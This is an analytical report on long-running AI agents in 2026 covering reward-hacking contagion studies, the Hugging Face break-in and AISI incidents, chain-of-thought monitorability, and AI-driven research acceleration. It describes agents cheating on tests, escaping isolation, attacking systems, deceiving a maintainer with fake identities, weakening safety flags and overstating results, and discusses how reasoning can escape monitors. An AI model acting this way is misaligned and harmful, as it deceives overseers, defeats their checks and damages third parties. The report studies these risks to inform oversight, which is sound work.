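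Suppose a developer has computing power for 100,000 training attempts. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 10,000 attempts, enough for a model to learn a separate trick for each. With a thousand kinds, each gets only 100. Reasoning about what the grader will reward is useful in every kind of task, so the model practices it on all 100,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which enough variety makes such reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is rare at first.

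Developers of long-horizon agents want them to handle unfamiliar work, and varied training is the natural way to achieve this. But varied training also makes it harder for a model to succeed with narrow tricks, so it may replace many small faults with a single general fault.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Long projects often involve several agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and explain why it couldn't finish.

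In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table covers one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results come from several experiments, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
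| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, followed by the same warning | 20% |

Whether a cheat was labelled accepted or rejected clearly matters. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, and some cited it in their reasoning. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were merely told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty record and no such statement. But even a rejected cheat gave agents a working method, which may be why a third of them still cheated after an AI reviewer had caught nearly every example.

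Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, which removed most of the difference. A developer could therefore reduce this carryover by restarting agents between tasks, though the agents would lose some of their memory.

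In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

About four-fifths of the agents ran on that single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so autonomy does not inevitably make a model susceptible. The tasks were also short, with at most 20 tool uses, so the study is better evidence about agents that share work than about agents that run for a long time. Still, testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the cheating.

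### Two incidents in July 2026

That month, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. Agents got out, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used a message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on any task in the test, and they spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results. Some agents had read about the test online and believed the program also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in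 didn't improve their scores.

Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved before. We would expect this from the reward formula, because when honest success is impossible, an agent can succeed only by cheating. The agents most involved had also used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some tried riskier strategies as their effort increased. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those with harder tasks also tend to run longer, and the figures can't separate the effects of difficulty and running time.

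The number of agents also mattered. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. That agent could then tell all the others, so their chances would no longer be independent. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), one agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed. Some agents refused to take part, but at most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

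OpenAI had run the test with weaker safeguards than its products use, and without the monitors that read agents' written reasoning. In a test it built afterward, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a second incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing models' hacking skills with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to win a maintainer's approval. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports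 that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm.

Here too, the agents faced tasks they apparently couldn't solve. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tests incorrectly. AISI said the lack of an apparent solution pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. It had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

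### The argument over "rogue"

News reports often described these agents as having gone rogue. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues, though he takes the incidents seriously. Several analysts in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) point out that the testers had deliberately removed safeguards and that the agents were pursuing objectives people had given them. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, sees a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way." In his view, the developers gave the agents a task in an insecure environment, and the agents found the vulnerability.

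This explanation fits much of the evidence. Nobody has shown that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, and impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a test-taking habit account for much of what they did. It also suggests practical fixes, such as removing broken tasks and running tests under the same monitoring as products.

But it doesn't make the agents safe. The danger Bengio and colleagues describe can arise when an agent meets an obstacle to its goal, even if the agent has no malice and the goal was assigned to it. Better isolation will help, but OpenAI had tested its environment beforehand, and the agents still got through using flaws that nobody had known about. Some agents also strayed from their assigned task. NPR reports that some gave up their remaining computing resources to gather information for the others, and the investigators found that the agents' motives varied and were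 sometimes unclear.

Incidents also occurred outside OpenAI and AISI. ABC News reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their models within weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users.

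## Whether agents are easier to oversee because they work in readable steps

Investigators could follow much of the Hugging Face break-in because the agents had written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting. If this text reliably shows what an agent is about to do and why, agents may be easier to oversee than other powerful AI systems, which would be a safety reason to build them. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, both worried about AI taking control, but in 2023 they disagreed over whether agents' reasoning would stay readable. Christiano thought agents built from language models were unusually safe, while Habryka expected developers to train agents in a way that would make them hard to read.

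### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano considered scaffolds such as AutoGPT, where the model's answer at each step is something like a guess at what a sensible person would do. He argued that such an agent pursues its goal through steps a human would rate highly, and that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score that the agent could cheat. He thought these agents could become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

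He also argued that better scaffolding lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thought a simpler model was less likely to secretly pursue something else while behaving well in training. Splitting a task into parts that people understand also lets them see what the system is doing and gives them more places to intervene. His central claim was that, at a fixed level of capability, a system is safer the more it relies on scaffolding and the less it relies on a larger model.

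Habryka replied in the comments that this described hardly any real systems. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't work and that breaking tasks into readable parts improved performance on almost none of them. He said training on human ratings already pushed models to plan internally, because it rewarded short answers. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, and said this would not produce "anything that is particularly easy to audit or align." He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, revealing less of how a model reached its answer.

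Christiano offered to bet on the trend. He guessed that end-to-end training would improve performance slightly at most, and that models trained this way would still use steps that at least looked understandable. He partly agreed about faithfulness, because he expected the reasoning on any given question to become less informative over time as stronger models could immediately answer questions that weaker ones had to work through in writing.

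He then revised his post to clarify, much as Habryka had suggested, that his claim was about better scaffolding and not better end-to-end training. After that, their disagreement was more about which agents developers would build than about which agents would be safe.

Habryka said he knew of no fair test in which splitting up a task beat good prompting. Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, and its creators had shown that several parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that a company like OpenAI would solve such a problem mostly with reinforcement learning and add a little scaffolding afterward.

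Other commenters found problems even with the scaffolds Christiano favored. If one model scores the actions that another proposes, an agent set up to get its proposals accepted may exploit the scorer's mistakes. Christiano doubted that scaffolding alone would be competitive. He also wanted to train models, with rewards based on an overseer's judgment of each action rather than on the action's consequences. MONA later tested a similar method.

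### Goals in plain words

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued in 2023 that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the agents they described, the scaffold stores beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences, so a user can state a goal in words instead of designing a reward for it. The video-game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin had learned the wrong goal from its rewards. A language agent told to collect the coin should look for it. People can also open the agent's memory and read its plans.

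One worry is that the language model inside an agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it would struggle to act on them, because it could not learn from its prompt that its text was steering an agent or how that agent worked. The model would also lose its memory at the end of each call, so it would have to hide any plan where it could find it again but no observer would notice.

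These obstacles are much smaller now. Developers train models specifically to act as agents, and a model usually sees a long record of its earlier steps. The hidden code in the MONA loan experiment also showed that a model can hide information between steps.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction in 2023 | Who made it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training will make a big difference to what agents can do | Habryka | Right |
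| It will make at most a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Agents could become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appears | Christiano | Wrong for the agents developers built |
| Models trained end to end will still write steps that look readable | Christiano | Mostly right, but weakening in 2026 |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful as models improve | Habryka; Christiano agreed for questions of fixed difficulty | Increasingly right |
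| Splitting a task among copies that can't see each other's work has a 50% chance of helping as much as written reasoning does | Christiano | Unclear, since agents on long projects often read each other's work |
| Stating goals in words makes agents less likely to pursue the wrong thing | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Doubtful for agents trained on outcomes |

Habryka's guess about OpenAI came close to describing today's products, but Christiano's forecast about reward hacking was clearly wrong. In November 2026, four months after the break-in, the best agent still matched human professionals on only 41% of the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index.

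Christiano was wrong about what developers would build, but this does not refute his conditional claim. Scaffolds around models trained only for conversation never became useful enough to show whether they would cheat at a human level of ability. His error still matters a great deal to anyone who supported agents in 2023 on the grounds that they would be readable.

### What written reasoning can catch

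Agents trained end to end remained readable at first. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a hard problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. If a harmful plan needs this kind of working, it has to be worked out in the text, where a monitor (usually another model) can look for it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

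OpenAI tested how well the approach works in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the reasoning reveals its effect.
- Process tests check whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can tell that the result has some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

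OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. It also found that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced this advantage. At the time, Christiano seemed to have been right that models trained end to end would keep writing comprehensible steps.

More reassurance came in March 2026, when OpenAI measured how well 13 models could control their own written reasoning, for example by leaving out a certain word when asked to. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model that fails at this will probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think. The Decoder cautioned that low control doesn't guarantee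 that a monitor can rely on the text, because training directly on the reasoning could still distort it.

It is also unclear how far such results apply to agents. Some developers of open models train agent skills separately from mathematical reasoning, so the text an agent writes during a long task may differ from what the same model writes when answering a math question.

### The decline in 2026

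GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models on the company's standard tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehavior. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model often wrote shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Sometimes it wrote almost nothing. OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the shift, which tracked the model's growing ability to do tasks without writing out the steps.

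A plan can escape a monitor because the model doesn't need to write it down, or because the model can write something misleading. OpenAI then studied what drives each. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured a model's ability without a chain of thought and its control over what its chain of thought contains. They examined how both are affected by pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models.

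| Change in how developers build models | Measured effect | How it could weaken monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | More ability without written reasoning | The model can leave out steps it would once have written |
| Some changes in architecture | More ability without written reasoning | The same |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the reasoning | The model may be able to write what a monitor wants to see |
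| Training on model-generated text | Can increase control over the reasoning | The same |

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies because a model that could hide a plan may never do so. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Habryka therefore predicted the decline correctly but was only partly right about its cause. He blamed end-to-end training, which does seem able to give models more control over what they write, although OpenAI's March results suggested the opposite. But models' growing ability to reason without writing it down comes from better pretraining. A developer that had kept using scaffolds but adopted each new and larger base model would have faced that problem too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further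 evidence that better pretraining consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning.

This matters even for tasks that take days, because an agent works one step at a time. If the hardest single decision in a week's work would take a person three minutes, a model that can solve three-minute problems without writing out its reasoning could complete the whole job while explaining very little. The monitor would still see every action, but in OpenAI's 2025 tests, actions were much less informative than reasoning.

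Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some ways faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had expected. They wrote their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, for the institute, which had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drawing on interviews with 25 experts.

Readable reasoning is also only part of what a monitor needs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a sequence of five conditions that must all hold, and recommends looking for the earliest failed condition when several indicators fail at once. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm. It may not if it is too weak, if the model evades it, or if the monitor, which is another AI, colludes with the model. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently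 of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

### Which design choices help, and what they cost

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on written reasoning for it. Several design choices could extend the time that written reasoning can support a safety case.

| Choice | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reward or penalize the reasoning itself | Models learning to write what graders like | Developers can't train reasoning to be shorter, tidier or free of bad intentions |
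| Use a smaller model that thinks for longer | Silent reasoning | More computing power for each task |
| Train the reasoning to be informative | Reasoning that leaves out what matters | An extra training stage, which breaks the rule in the first row |
| Limit progress in pretraining | Silent reasoning in future models | Slower progress overall |

OpenAI has committed not to train the reasoning of its frontier models directly. If graders punish reasoning that mentions cheating, a model may stop mentioning it and continue to cheat. The rule takes little effort to follow but is easy to break by accident. In 2026, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained on the reasoning of some models, and it built a system to detect such mistakes. Its investigation concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be large. Reasoning can also become less useful to monitors even when developers follow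 the rule. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewarding the wrong outcome can have this effect, so a faulty test may teach a model to cheat and also make the cheating harder to see.

The best-supported option is to run a smaller model and let it think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this can match the ability of a larger model that thinks briefly, while making the system easier to monitor. This option is close to what Christiano recommended in 2023, and the finding supports his conditional claim. It uses more computing power on every task, which adds up quickly for agents that run for hours. It isn't available at the frontier, because the hardest tasks need both the largest model and a long time to think.

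Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose to restore readability through training. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, a quantity called mutual information:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading

If a monitor initially gives a 50% chance that an agent will delete a file, it has one bit of uncertainty. If the agent's reasoning makes it 99% sure, about 0.08 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.92 bits. The method improved monitoring both in three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately degraded and in models in their normal state. It uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. But reasoning in a private code would contain just as much information if it predicted the output equally well, so developers would still have to check that people can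 read the reasoning.

The most expensive choice is to hold back pretraining. Developers measure progress there by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures and proposes perplexity as a shared measure to inform safety standards and the future pace of development. Since lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning, a limit on how low it may go would help preserve monitoring as well as slow progress.

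Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models with downloadable weights to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap would roughly halve the pace of progress. The remaining progress would come mostly from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which can give models more control over their written reasoning. Developers who accepted a cap would therefore still need to keep their graders away from that reasoning.

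## Whether better agents speed up AI research itself

A cap on pretraining would slow AI progress, but agents may already be speeding it up. An agent that can run experiments for days can help build its successor, which can then help build the next one. Few other capabilities have this effect; better translation, for example, does little to speed up work on the next model. If long-running agents shorten the whole process, a developer that pursues them will also reach other capabilities sooner, including dangerous ones. Anthropic's 2024 case for starting early works only if this effect is small.

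### Automated research as a goal

In fall 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its measurements showed it had reached this goal. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By "intern," OpenAI means a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. This standard is fairly lenient, because a person still picks the task and can step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The more ambitious 2028 target is a system that would advance both AI capabilities and alignment, though still under human supervision.

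OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher partly because it could also do safety research. But the company says it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies that weekend to slow down voluntarily.

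Agents that do research inside a company can also affect the safeguards meant to monitor them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report from OpenAI about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards for flagging bad behavior by AI.

Anthropic's plan also depends on AI improving AI, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. The company tracks how much of its AI research and development is led by its model Claude. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

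### How a faster part speeds up the whole

Suppose that agents do a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. The table gives other combinations. These are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

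| Share of the work agents speed up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

As agents get faster, extending them to more of the work soon matters more than speeding them up further. If agents already do 80% of the work ten times faster, making them infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 5, while extending them to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9. Even if Claude did Anthropic's 26% of the work instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 1.35 times, so any larger speed-up must come partly from help with tasks that people still lead.

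The formula leaves out computing power. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish, and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. The formula also treats all work as equally valuable, although a good idea can matter more than many quick experiments.

It also does not account for how people change what they do. METR (2026) surveyed workers about their use of AI and asked separately about speed and value, because people with a fast assistant take on extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the time. The same caution applies to the amount of code people write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers'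 output, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Checking results takes time too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI reported on 18 November that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

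The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users.

A rough calculation shows what such rates are worth. Say a task takes a researcher three hours, handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and the researcher starts over whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 46%, the expected time is

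0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours

which is 1.6 times faster than doing the task alone. At 79% the researcher works 3.4 times faster, and at 25% only 1.2 times. This probably understates the benefit, since a failed attempt often needs a hint rather than a fresh start, and the researcher can do something else while the agent works.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even without a better model. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but OpenAI says that a switch to more expensive models can also raise this figure.

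The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore be starting to contribute ideas as well as code. In OpenAI's August data, high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

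### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has the best outside evidence on whether all this makes the models themselves improve faster. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and benchmarks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

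The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

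METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The 80% guess is much harder to judge than the benchmark trend, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life."

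Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of that one. But the earlier jump shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace, and an outsider looking only at benchmark scores could mistake the effect of such a method for that of automated research.

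Computing power for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more of these chips. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

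If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half. If he is right, governments could slow the acceleration by restricting research compute.

### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backward in three steps from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster people must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

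The first step separates software from hardware. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If better methods normally supply a share a of progress and hardware grows at its usual pace, then methods must improve m times as fast to double the total, where

(1 − a) + a × m = 2, so m = 1 + 1/a

m is 3 if a is one half and 2.5 if a is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

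Next, she assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally for finding better methods. With computing power held fixed, progress on methods then grows with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up by the square of m, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so people need still more help to keep up the pace. Her resulting estimate is about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. This means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times the staff.

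In the same model, a speed-up in labor produces a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. If labor goes 3.6 times faster, as in the illustration above, methods improve 1.9 times as fast. If methods supply half of all progress, overall progress is then about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company to disclose the question in an earlier staff survey and how long people had spent answering it.

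OpenAI's survey suggests a much smaller effect. The median respondent, out of 101, would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If a team's output were proportional to its staff, this would mean that agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, but 1.7 is far below 10. Either Anthropic gets far more from its agents than OpenAI does, or at least one group is badly misjudging their value. Tadepalli's argument would narrow the gap, because if research compute also grew faster than before, labor did not have to speed up as much.

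The effect may also compound. If a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and each such gain makes research 1.5 times faster, the next year's worth takes four months and the one after that less than three. The total never exceeds 18 months, no matter how many years' worth of progress are added. Real progress would hit some limit before then. If each gain instead only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, every year's worth keeps taking six months.

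Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also takes METR's findings to mean that no clear bottlenecks would prevent this. METR's finding is narrower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A short period of doubled progress can't show whether the next gain will be larger or smaller than the last.

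### When agents do the research alone

In two studies, agents had to do a whole piece of research, and they did badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty.

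Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because nobody at Anthropic had to hand a whole project to an agent. A researcher there can choose the question, have agents build and run twenty experiments, throw out the misleading results and pursue the most promising experiment. In the tests, the agents had to make those choices themselves. Under the formula, agents could speed up research a lot even if they are useless at choosing, as long as choosing takes a small share of the time. But the time people still need for choosing limits the speed-up.

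OpenAI's figures fit the same pattern, with agents doing well at monitoring a training run and poorly at some core engineering. The models also differed, since METR's data included unreleased ones and the two that Epoch AI tested without knowledge of the method were older. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest, so the doubling may not extend to work that requires judgment.

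Two research questions and one training method are a small sample, and newer models may do much better. For now, the evidence supports a substantial speed-up under human direction, but it doesn't show that agents can run the research themselves. METR's public estimate covers all help from AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of agents that work for hours from the effect of quick help with code.

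This pattern is discouraging for safety research. An agent can work toward a higher benchmark score, but a question such as whether a model is hiding its intentions often has no quick check. Agents may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, unless developers put more people and computing power into alignment. OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, but the company linked the increase to new hires, staff transfers and the Hugging Face incident.

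### What Anthropic meant by meeting its threshold

According to Cotra, Anthropic meets its automated-research threshold when it observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic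 risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met it, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

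Anthropic was therefore saying that it expected its current models to cause a doubling, which is enough under the policy, not that it had measured one. This is consistent with METR's benchmark estimate, whose interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. The baselines also differ, since the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier pace and METR compared it with the pace over a fixed period. Cotra thought the same evidence showed that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

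Basing an early warning on expectations makes sense because security projects and better monitoring take months, and by the time a company had measured a clear doubling, the pace could have risen again. But outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast based on unreleased models, so the company largely decides for itself when the warning applies.

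## Whether developers staged or slowed the work

Developers largely judge for themselves when a threshold applies, so the work they have delayed or restricted is better evidence of how they weigh safety against speed than their policies are. They can limit training, for example by delaying a run or denying the model internet access during it. They can also restrict how their own staff and systems use a finished model, or limit its release to customers.

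Only limits on training or internal use slow the development of agents, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Small audiences and confirmation prompts

Anthropic kept its first computer-use model off the internet during training, checked it against the company's safety framework, and released it in October 2024 as a public beta for developers. It built classifiers to flag abuse. With a US election weeks away, it monitored election-related requests and nudged the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. Anthropic left much of the protection against prompt injection to the developers and told them to keep the model away from sensitive data.

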